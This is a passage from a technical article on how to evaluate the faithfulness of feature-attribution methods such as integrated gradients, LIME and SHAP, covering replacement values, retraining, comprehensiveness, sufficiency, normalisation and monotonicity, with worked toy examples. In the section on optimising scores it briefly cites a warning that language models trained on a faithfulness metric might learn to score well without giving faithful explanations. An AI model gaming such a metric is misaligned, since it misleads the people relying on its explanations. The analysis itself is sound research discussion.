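| Draws conditional on the other features | 0.9 | 0 |

Drawing x3 conditional on x4 always returns 1, because x4 is 1 and the two features are equal. This never creates an impossible input, but it leaves the output unchanged even though the network uses x3. A network that ignored x4 would also show no fall in output when either feature was removed alone, so conditional removal can't reveal which of the two a network uses.

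*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) recommends independent draws, which are "true to the model", for questions such as why a model refused a loan, and conditional draws, which are "true to the data", for questions such as what causes a drug response in RNA sequences, where the model is only a tool for studying biology. Because faithfulness concerns the model, it favours independent draws. Conditional draws are also hard to carry out, because they require knowing how the removed features are distributed for every combination of kept ones. Liu and colleagues built artificial datasets with known distributions partly for this reason.

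Inpainting is a form of conditional sampling for images, in which a second, generative model fills the gap with something that fits the surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this fails. A classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, so a faithful attribution highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generative model paints new snow, and the faithful attribution gets a bad score because the classifier's output hardly changes.

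### When the altered input is unlike the training data

Jain and colleagues give an example of the out-of-distribution problem. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. When the researchers blacked out small patches, its prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It misclassified the image whether they covered the most relevant, the least relevant or random patches. The score for "flatworm" fell because of the black squares themselves, which look a little like a crossword, rather than because of what they covered.

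The same happened across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Once a quarter of an image was black, the network's answers were mostly unrelated to the picture. The researchers then removed the top-ranked patches according to four attributions: one made for the network itself, one for a copy trained from different starting weights, one for a different kind of network, and a random one. The network's answers changed at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test couldn't distinguish a real attribution from a random one.

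A second small network shows why such scores can be arbitrary:

g(x) = f(x) − 0.5·max(0, x4 − x3 − 0.5)

If x3 and x4 are always equal in the data, the extra term is always 0, so f and g give the same output for every real input and training could produce either network. IG with a zero reference also gives both the same attribution, because x3 and x4 stay equal along the line from zero to the input. But setting x3 to 0 lowers f by 0.3 and g by 0.55, so the same attribution would get different scores.

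Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this worry more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but that on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the training settings, which nobody means to measure. They reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether the output fell because of lost information or because of a strange input. For one trained model, they say, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output.

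If a BERT model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, removing an input's only word leaves just a mask token. That token never appeared in the sentiment data, yet every faithfulness score for the model depends on its output for it.

Their first experiment compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers for text, ten times each on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classifying film reviews (SST-2). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same words in all five ways, so any difference in accuracy between them came from how the words were removed.

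Attention masks and mask tokens worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 5.5 percentage points. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews. The most elaborate option, averaging over plausible words proposed by a language model, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best. This suggests that realistic replacements aren't always better, although accuracy only indirectly measures how strange an input is. Plausible but wrong words can also mislead a model that would have handled a gap correctly.

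### Why rankings change with the replacement value

An unsuitable replacement value would matter less if it lowered every method's score equally. Picard and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacement schemes, including zero, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. They used two common tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and gives a better score the faster the output falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

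The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement value, so a researcher could pick a value that favours a preferred method. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly measured which method moved the images out of that region fastest. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet-50, and insertion rankings were somewhat less stable.

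A linear model is enough to explain the effect. If feature xi has weight wi and the test replaces it with ri, the output falls by

wi · (xi − ri)

IG with reference x′ gives the feature the attribution

wi · (xi − x′i)

If the replacement value equals the reference input, integrated gradients (IG) ranks the features exactly by their effect in the test, so no other method can do better on that test.

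Features x3 and x4 of the example network behave this way. With 0 as both reference and replacement, IG's attributions equal the drops in the output, 0.3 and 0.1. If the test instead replaces x3 with 0.8 and x4 with 0, the drops are 0.06 and 0.1, so a good ranking puts x4 first. IG with a zero reference still puts x3 first, so it scores worse than IG with the reference (0, 0, 0.8, 0), which gives 0.06 and 0.1. Both versions are correct for their own reference, but the test gives a higher score to the one whose reference matches the replacement values.

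When features interact, the advantage is no longer guaranteed. IG assigns 0.2 each to x1 and x2, but setting either one alone to zero does not change the output, even though IG also uses a zero baseline.

Picard and colleagues proved that IG, gradient times input and two perturbation methods, occlusion and RISE, are all optimal for a linear model when removed features are set to zero. They also considered a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. The expected change in the output is then wi/2, which depends only on the feature's weight, so they conclude that plain gradients perform best. Their proof has a sign error. Positive noise raises the output when the weight is positive, so gradients put the largest increases first, not the largest falls. The error doesn't change the broader point that the best ranking for the same model and input depends on how the test alters the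 features.

A similar mismatch may affect the experiments of Hase and colleagues. Their test removed features with attention masks. LIME also used attention masks to build its attributions, while IG used a sequence of mask tokens as its reference. LIME scored much better, and some of its lead may come from using the same removal method as the test.

The choice of replacement value can hide differences between attribution methods, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans.

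| Way of removing patches | Random ranking | Attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| White, brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| Attention mask | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues found that with black patches, the network lost confidence so fast that the methods looked no better than a random ranking, but with attention masks they all clearly beat it. The best method also depended on the replacement used, although the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlapped. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

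A good replacement should remove information and keep the input familiar, but these aims conflict. Picard and colleagues measured removed information by the fall in the logits, and familiarity by the distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal representation. Existing replacements that removed more information also produced less familiar images. They proposed an image optimised for each network so that the activations just before its last layer are zero. This image balanced the two aims better, though that is partly to be expected, because the optimisation targets nearly the same quantity as the measure of removed information.

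### Retraining without the feature

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make the altered inputs familiar by retraining. Their procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
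3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in favour of the attribution method.

They trained five networks for each setting and repeated the procedure with several fractions of the pixels replaced. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from missing information.

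The same effect was clearer on an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were removed.

On three image datasets, gradients, IG and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. Two settings make this weaker evidence against IG. The researchers used a black reference and replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, and they ranked pixels by signed attributions. When they squared the attributions, which removes the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random.

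Correlated features cause a deeper problem. In the example data, x3 and x4 are always equal. If ROAR removes x3, a new network can rely more on x4 without losing accuracy. x3 then appears unimportant, although the original network used it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all redundant features are gone, which is why they remove increasing shares of the features. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small photographs in which accuracy with the IG and DeepSHAP rankings didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

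Retraining also means that accuracy is measured on a new network, while the attribution explains the original one. Hooker and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. Unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that the pixels were uninformative, because the new network can find other clues. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to generate reference images, therefore treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

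Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method can improve its ROAR score without giving any better information about the network. They blurred finished attribution maps, which uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about them. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions. Some of the individual differences were small.

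The shape of the removed area explains much of this. A network retrained on bird photographs with half of the pixels removed at random reached 71% accuracy. When a random rectangle of the same area was removed instead, accuracy was only 28%, though neither method used any knowledge of the network. Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but one large gap can hide the whole bird. Smoothness may therefore improve a map's ROAR ranking as much as faithfulness does.

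### Networks trained to accept gaps

Another approach is to train one network on both complete and partly masked inputs, then explain and test that network. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

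The training also changed the scores of attribution methods. On SNLI, IG's comprehensiveness rose from 34.0 to 43.2 and LIME's fell from 82.2 to 75.3. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, IG's fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and LIME's from 52.0 to 36.3. Hase and colleagues think that ordinary models often score higher because strange inputs make it easier to push their confidence to an extreme. But the two kinds of model may also rely on different words, so the scores alone can't prove this explanation. Either way, a higher score on an ordinary model isn't a reason to prefer that model.

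A similar approach is possible with images. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing at random, its predictions stayed the same until many more patches were removed. A vision transformer didn't need retraining, because patches can be left out of its input entirely instead of being painted black. With patches left out, the network's own attribution came first in the removal test, far ahead of the random one.

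Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make training for gaps part of the definition of faithfulness. Under their definition, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the measured effects of a given set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model has been trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs.

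Blacking out pixels for an ordinary ResNet-50 fails the second condition, so the test can't show whether an attribution is faithful. The researchers, from the company Guide Labs, built the language model Steerling-8B to meet this condition. During training, a program replaces anywhere from none to all of the words with a mask token. The model learns to restore them, and so learns that the token means "no information here".

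The rule is a sound warning, but it excludes most networks already in use, and their owners still need some way to check an attribution. Training on random gaps also doesn't make every gap familiar to the network, because an attribution test removes the most informative words together, which random masking rarely does in a long text. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and a tester can check it by measuring accuracy after random removal, as Hase and colleagues did.

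### A rule for each data type

For tables, replacement values should be drawn from the training data independently of the kept features, because the aim is to test the model. Strongly correlated features should be removed as a group, so that the draw doesn't create impossible combinations such as a two-year-old with a pension. Conditional draws are appropriate only if the question is about the data and there are enough examples to estimate the conditional distributions.

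For text, an attention mask or the model's own mask token is a better choice than zeros. If the model can be retrained and the retrained version will be the one in use, it is best to train it with random gaps in the input first, which makes deleting words acceptable too.

For images, leaving out patches is the preferred method if the network is a vision transformer. For other networks, it is better to train with random gaps if possible. If the network can't be changed, the test needs several replacement values, such as the mean colour and a blur, with a random ranking included each time. A replacement is unsuitable if the random ranking scores as well as the real attributions, and the results show that one method is better than another only if the order holds for all the remaining replacements. ROAR is suitable for finding which pixels carry information in a dataset, but not for testing the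 attribution of one particular network.

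## Scoring comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition of comprehensiveness that most later studies use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

### One cut-off or several

Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class for the input x, and let r be the set of words that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is then

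m(x) − m(x without r)

Both terms use the same class, even if the classifier would predict another one for the shortened text. A high value means that the removed words mattered to the prediction, and a negative value means that the model gave the class a higher probability without them.

An attribution scores every word instead of selecting a set of words, so the tester has to choose a cut-off k and remove the k highest-ranked words. For a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each dataset. They also defined an average over several cut-offs, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Their sum includes a sixth term for the untouched text, where the fall in the model's predicted probability is always zero, so they divide by six. Leaving that term out and dividing by five makes every score 20% higher, which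 matters when comparing scores from two papers.

The procedure is the same for words, pixels and columns of a table:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the top k features.
3. Run the model on the altered input and read the same output score as before.
4. Record the fall from the original output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other cut-offs, keeping the ranking fixed, and average the falls.

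The score for a whole dataset is the mean over its inputs.

### The score on the example network

The example network has only four features, so the average can cover every cut-off from k = 1 to k = 4. The program replaces each removed feature with 0. IG and DeepLIFT both give (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), so the program removes x3 first, then x1 and x2 in either order, and x4 last. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1), so the program removes x3 first, x4 second, and the redundant pair, x1 and x2, last. GradientSHAP with the references (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), so x1, x2 and x4 tie behind x3.

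| Removal order | Fall at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2, x4 (IG, DeepLIFT) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| x3, x4, x1, x2 (gradient times input) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.475 |
| x3, x1, x4, x2 (possible for GradientSHAP) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

GradientSHAP can get any of these three averages, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

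Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derived a formula that explains such numbers. It splits the total change in the output into the separate effects of single features and the joint effects of groups. A joint effect appears only when the last member of the group is gone, and it then stays in the sum until the end. With n features, an effect that appears at step p therefore counts n − p + 1 times. In IG's order, the effect of x3 counts four times, that of the pair twice and that of x4 once:

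(4 · 0.3 + 2 · 0.4 + 1 · 0.1) / 4 = 0.525

In the order of gradient times input, x4 counts three times but the larger effect of the pair only once, which gives 0.475.

Redundant features can also mask the effect of removing each other. Removing x1 at the second step changes nothing because x2 is still there, so at k = 2 IG looks worse than gradient times input. If the program removed x1 and x2 first, followed by x3 and x4, the falls would be 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Their average is 0.475, the same score as gradient times input, even though this order ranks x1 and x2 as the most important features and gradient times input treats them as irrelevant.

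Averaging over several cut-offs is still better than removing only one feature. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that it also covers inputs with several redundant words removed.

A reasonable attribution can still score lower than a less reasonable one. In an example adapted from Hama and colleagues, removing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers it by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which rank the features 1, 2, 3. Removing them cumulatively in that order lowers the output by 3, 3.5 and 4.5, an average of 3.67. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, a higher average of 3.83. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all orders, while comprehensiveness follows a single order, so the Shapley order may not score highest. Hama and colleagues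 prove that it does for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. If the function is also differentiable, IG also gives the highest-scoring order.

### Sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues paired comprehensiveness with sufficiency, which keeps the highest-ranked features and removes everything else:

m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the explanation has captured everything the model needed. Sufficiency tests whether it has captured enough, and a lower sufficiency score is better because a good selection should support the prediction on its own.

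The two scores can rank attributions in opposite orders. The table shows both for the example network, averaged over k = 1 to 4. The third row is the attribution that gives x1 all the credit for the pair.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Gradient times input, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.475 | 0.225 |
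| All credit to x1, (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 0.417 | 0.217 |

An attribution that gives all the credit to x1 scores worse than a random order on comprehensiveness, but no order scores better on sufficiency. Sufficiency is measured by keeping features, and x1 alone restores the full effect of the pair, so keeping x2 as well adds nothing. To eliminate that effect in the comprehensiveness test, the program has to remove both x1 and x2.

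Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes in the output. They conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of score by how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must list the principal reasons for refusing credit. Comprehensiveness is more relevant than sufficiency for a developer who wants to find every feature behind a biased decision, because a sufficient explanation may leave out a second, redundant cause.

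### Pixel flipping and deletion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used the same test earlier on images, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, scoring heat maps by disturbing regions of the picture in order of relevance. According to Hama and colleagues, Samek's group filled blocks of, for example, 9 by 9 pixels with random noise and stopped after 100 steps, which covered about a sixth of the image. DeYoung and colleagues took the idea of averaging over cut-offs from this work, and many papers call the averaged score AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

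Pixel flipping measures comprehensiveness by changing one pixel at a time. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), step k sets the pixel with the k-th highest relevance to zero or a random value. In *RISE* (2018), the deletion test continues until every pixel is zero, and the score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the share of pixels removed.

A low deletion score corresponds to high comprehensiveness. In the example network, the outputs after each removal in IG's order are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.375, which is the original output of 0.9 minus the comprehensiveness of 0.525. For gradient times input, the average is 0.425. Some programs join the points with straight lines and include the starting point, which adds 0.1 to both results here. Hama and colleagues show that this difference doesn't depend on the order, so it can't affect how methods rank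 on one input.

Hama and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.27 with integrated gradients for a photograph of an albatross. They took this to mean that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the network could no longer detect the bird at all. The insertion score corresponds to sufficiency, but a larger area under the insertion curve is better.

### Ties, cut-offs and signs

Comprehensiveness depends only on how the attributions rank the features. The attributions (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (3, 2, 100, 1) both score 0.525 on the example network, although the amounts in the second are far off. A method that gets the order right can therefore violate completeness without lowering its score. The score is suitable for testing a list of the most important words, but it can't support a claim that one word contributed twice as much as another.

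Ties need an explicit rule. The useless list (0.8, 0, 0, 0) puts x1 first and leaves the other three features tied. If the program takes tied features in input order, the list scores 0.475, as much as gradient times input. If it breaks ties at random, the list scores 0.4 on average, less than a random order does. It is therefore safer to break ties at random several times and average the scores. The problem is worst for attributions with many exact zeros.

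Which method scores highest can depend on the cut-off. On the example network, IG and gradient times input tie at k = 1, gradient times input scores higher at k = 2, and IG scores higher at k = 3. At k = 4 every method gets 0.8, because all the features have been removed and their ranking no longer matters. Published cut-offs differ widely. The *Metrics* page of BEExAI, a library for tabular data, gives a single cut-off of 30% of the features. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages over one to five tokens for short texts and over 1% to 5% of the tokens for long ones. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) points out that comprehensiveness naturally rises with the share of words removed, so a higher score may only reflect a larger cut-off.

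The score also depends on how the change in output is measured. The evaluation framework for highlight explanations measures falls in the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4. On this scale, gradient times input and the order that removes the redundant pair first no longer tie, but score 0.94 and 1.07 respectively. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts only whether the predicted class changes. If the example network predicts "positive" whenever its output is above 0.55, the prediction changes at three of the four cut-offs in the order of gradient times input, but at only two in IG's order. This reverses the ranking of the two methods.

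For a classifier, the program should normally sort by signed attributions, because removing a feature that counts against the predicted class raises the output and lowers the score. In a model that adds the contributions 0.3 and −0.5, sorting by signed value gives output drops of 0.3 after the first removal and −0.2 after both, an average of 0.05. Sorting by absolute value gives −0.5 and −0.2, an average of −0.35, although the attribution is exactly right in both cases.

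Even when features are sorted properly, comprehensiveness can miss attributions with the wrong sign. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied attention weights, which are never negative and so mark every feature as supporting the model's answer. In many cases, removing the tenth of an image's regions with the most attention made a model more confident in its answer. The paper proposed a direct check, which is to remove the feature with the largest absolute attribution and see whether the output moves in the direction that its sign predicts. It found that comprehensiveness and three other common scores couldn't detect these sign errors. The check takes only one extra run of the model, but it covers only one feature per input.

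### When the output is a quantity

Regression models predict quantities such as prices, and a good explanation of a price includes features that lower it. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) therefore sort features by absolute attribution and record the absolute change in the output. With signed attributions on a dataset of diamonds, the curve changed quickly at first, then hardly at all, then quickly again, because the features with large negative attributions came last. With absolute values, the largest changes came first, as they should.

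If a model predicts a price of 100 + 50a − 60b, where a and b are both 1 and removal sets them to 0, the initial price is 90. Sorting by absolute value removes b first, which changes the price by 60, and then a, which leaves a total change of 10. The average change is 35, compared with 30 for the opposite order, so the order with b first correctly scores higher. But the two effects largely cancel at the second step. In a model with many features, such cancellation can make an important feature look unimportant because another feature with the opposite effect has already been removed.

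Hama and colleagues keep the signs of the changes and run the test twice. One run changes features in the order that should raise the output most, and the other uses the order that should lower it most. Each score is the area between the resulting curve and a straight line from the first output to the last. In the price example, the straight line is at 95 after one step and the two curves are at 150 and 40, so each is 55 away from the line. A random order has an expected score of zero for an additive model, but with interactions the expected score for a single run can differ from zero. The two runs take more computation than one score of absolute changes, but they separate increases from decreases.

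### Why scores don't carry over between models

In the ERASER tests, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437 on e-SNLI, whose texts average 16 tokens, and 0.028 on BoolQ, whose texts average 3,583. The two datasets were also tested with different networks. The highest score that any method could have reached on BoolQ is unknown, so the lower score doesn't show that LIME was far less faithful there.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with two linear models that have four features each, one with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the other with weights (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both models output 1 and the weights are the correct attributions. But the correct attributions score 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second concentrates its weight on fewer features.

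Interactions between features have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues also compare two models that combine features in pairs, one with OR and one with AND. The best possible score is 0.6 for the OR model, whose output doesn't change until both features in a pair are removed, and 0.925 for the AND model, where removing one is enough.

Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could reach for the same model and input:

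normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This calculation follows the paper's algorithm. The displayed equation instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, apparently by mistake. For the example network, the 24 possible orders score between 0.325 and 0.525. IG's order has the highest score, so IG gets 1, and gradient times input gets (0.475 − 0.325) / 0.2 = 0.75. A random order averages 0.46.

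Trying every order is feasible only for very short inputs, so Edin and colleagues use beam search for longer ones. The search builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. In the example network, a search with B = 1 starts with x3, then adds x4 because that gives the largest immediate fall, and ends with 0.475. With B = 2, it also keeps the partial order x3, x1, which gives a smaller immediate fall but leads to the true maximum of 0.525.

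Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods, including IG and DeepLIFT, on 12 language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation. The table gives the Kendall rank correlations for comprehensiveness, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

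| Longer texts from | Ranking of models | Ranking of attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The ranking of models changed more than the ranking of methods on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. For sufficiency, the correlation for models was as low as 0.43 on SST-2. The AG-News figure comes from only three models, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking is enough to lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.33. The toy models and the measured limits are stronger evidence than that figure.

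Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared scores across models without normalising them. One was by Hase and colleagues, who reported differences between ordinary models and models trained to handle inputs with gaps. Some of those differences may arise because the range of attainable scores differs between the models.

Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for methods tested on a single model. Normalisation can't change the order of the methods on one input, but it can across many inputs, because dividing by the range gives more weight to inputs where the range is narrow. This may be why the correlation for methods on SNLI is only 0.81.

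The main drawback of beam search is the amount of computation it needs. For N features, it takes about B·N² runs of the model, compared with N for the plain score. With B = 5, a text of 100 features took about a minute on a data-centre graphics card, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits for AG-News became stable only at B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some features in those texts have an effect only in combination, as x1 and x2 do.

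Forms of normalisation that need less computation solve less of the problem. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by a random baseline's score, so values above 1 are better than random. But the baseline's score can be close to zero, as it was on BoolQ in the ERASER tests, which makes the ratio meaningless.

Another option is to divide by the total change in output between the original and the fully altered input. This wouldn't help with the OR and AND models, because the total change is 1 in both. It also fails when the total change is too small to divide by. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) compared six networks that detect whether a driver's eyes are open, and normalised insertion scores were usable for all six networks on only 49 of 500 images.

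Normalisation doesn't remove every difference between models. On the Yelp texts, the best attribution method reached a normalised score of 0.75 for a BERT model but 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, but they haven't tested this.

### Optimising the score directly

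If a high score is what makes an attribution good, a program could search for the order of features with the highest score, without using an attribution method. Zhou and Shah raise this objection and show that the search is practical. They used beam search to find the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews. Hase and colleagues had already proposed several search methods for finding explanations.

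| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, B = 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Even with B = 1, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. It took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who measures quality by these scores has no reason to prefer LIME or IG.

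The usual reply is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A search could exploit the model's peculiar reactions to strange inputs. The second small network, g, differs from the example network only on unreal inputs such as x3 = 0 with x4 = 1. On g, the order x3, x1, x2, x4 scores 0.7125 instead of 0.525, because removing x4 last prolongs this impossible combination. A search would tend to select such orders whether or not they reflect anything the model learned. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (2025) similarly warns that models trained to score well on a faithfulness metric might learn to do so without giving faithful explanations.

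Zhou and Shah tested these worries in several ways. The search still did best on a measure it hadn't optimised, the share of words that had to be removed before the prediction changed, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. It scored 0.438, behind LIME's 0.527, on a correlation between attributions and the effects of removing single words. They also added random noise to the rankings, which should have made the search's scores collapse if it had relied on fragile combinations of words. Its scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the highest even after many words had changed places.

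In a harder test, Zhou and Shah gave training texts random labels and inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, so that a model had to rely on them. They measured what share of the planted words an explanation ranked at the top. The search and LIME both found all the planted words when these were single words. When sentences were planted in only one of the two classes, the search reached 0.92 and LIME 0.84. When both classes had planted sentences, the search reached only 0.67, behind LIME's 0.72. Removing a sentence that signals one class doesn't produce a text of the other class, so the fall in the output can be a poor guide to what the model relied on. An explanation can therefore have the highest possible comprehensiveness and still miss words the model relied on.

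Another argument for ordinary attribution methods is that the search returns only an order. For the example network, it would rank x3 first and x4 last, but it would not show that x3 contributed 0.3 of the total of 0.8. Zhou and Shah accept this limitation, but reply that explanation tools often show only the top features and that common scores ignore the values anyway. This is a fair account of current practice, but it doesn't help someone who needs the amounts.

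The experiments weaken the Goodhart objection but don't rule it out, because the main comparisons use only one model and the experiments plant only a few kinds of evidence. Zhou and Shah themselves recommend judging explanations by whether they improve performance on a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation. In a comparison of attribution methods, the search is most useful as a ceiling, which is how Edin and colleagues use it to normalise scores. Its own comprehensiveness score isn't evidence that it is more faithful, because it would score highest even if comprehensiveness measured the wrong thing.

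## Scoring monotonicity

Comprehensiveness averages how far the output falls, so a few strong features at the top of the ranking can produce a good score even if the rest are in the wrong order. Monotonicity scores compare the features with one another, based on the idea that a feature with a higher attribution should have a larger effect on the output. At least four formulas share the name, and IG's score on the example network ranges from 1/3 to perfect depending on which one is used.

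### Watching for a fall in the output

AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) is an open-source toolkit from IBM Research. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe its monotonicity check, which AIX360's documentation credits to a 2019 paper by Luss and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Start with every feature at its replacement value.
2. Put back the actual value of the least important feature that has a positive attribution.
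3. Record the probability of the predicted class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in increasing order of importance.

The attribution passes if the probability never falls. For IG on the example network, the program adds x4, then x1 and x2, then x3. The output goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so IG passes. IG would fail a stricter test that required a rise at every step, because the second member of the redundant pair adds nothing.

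We learn little about IG from this pass, however, because every other order passes too. The example network's output never falls when one of its features increases, a property that Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, calls individual monotonicity. Each step of the check raises only one feature, from 0 to 1, so no step can lower the output. Every order also passes for any other model with this property if each feature's actual value is at least as high as its replacement value. Credit models often have this property by design. As Chen notes, one more overdue payment should never improve a person's credit score.

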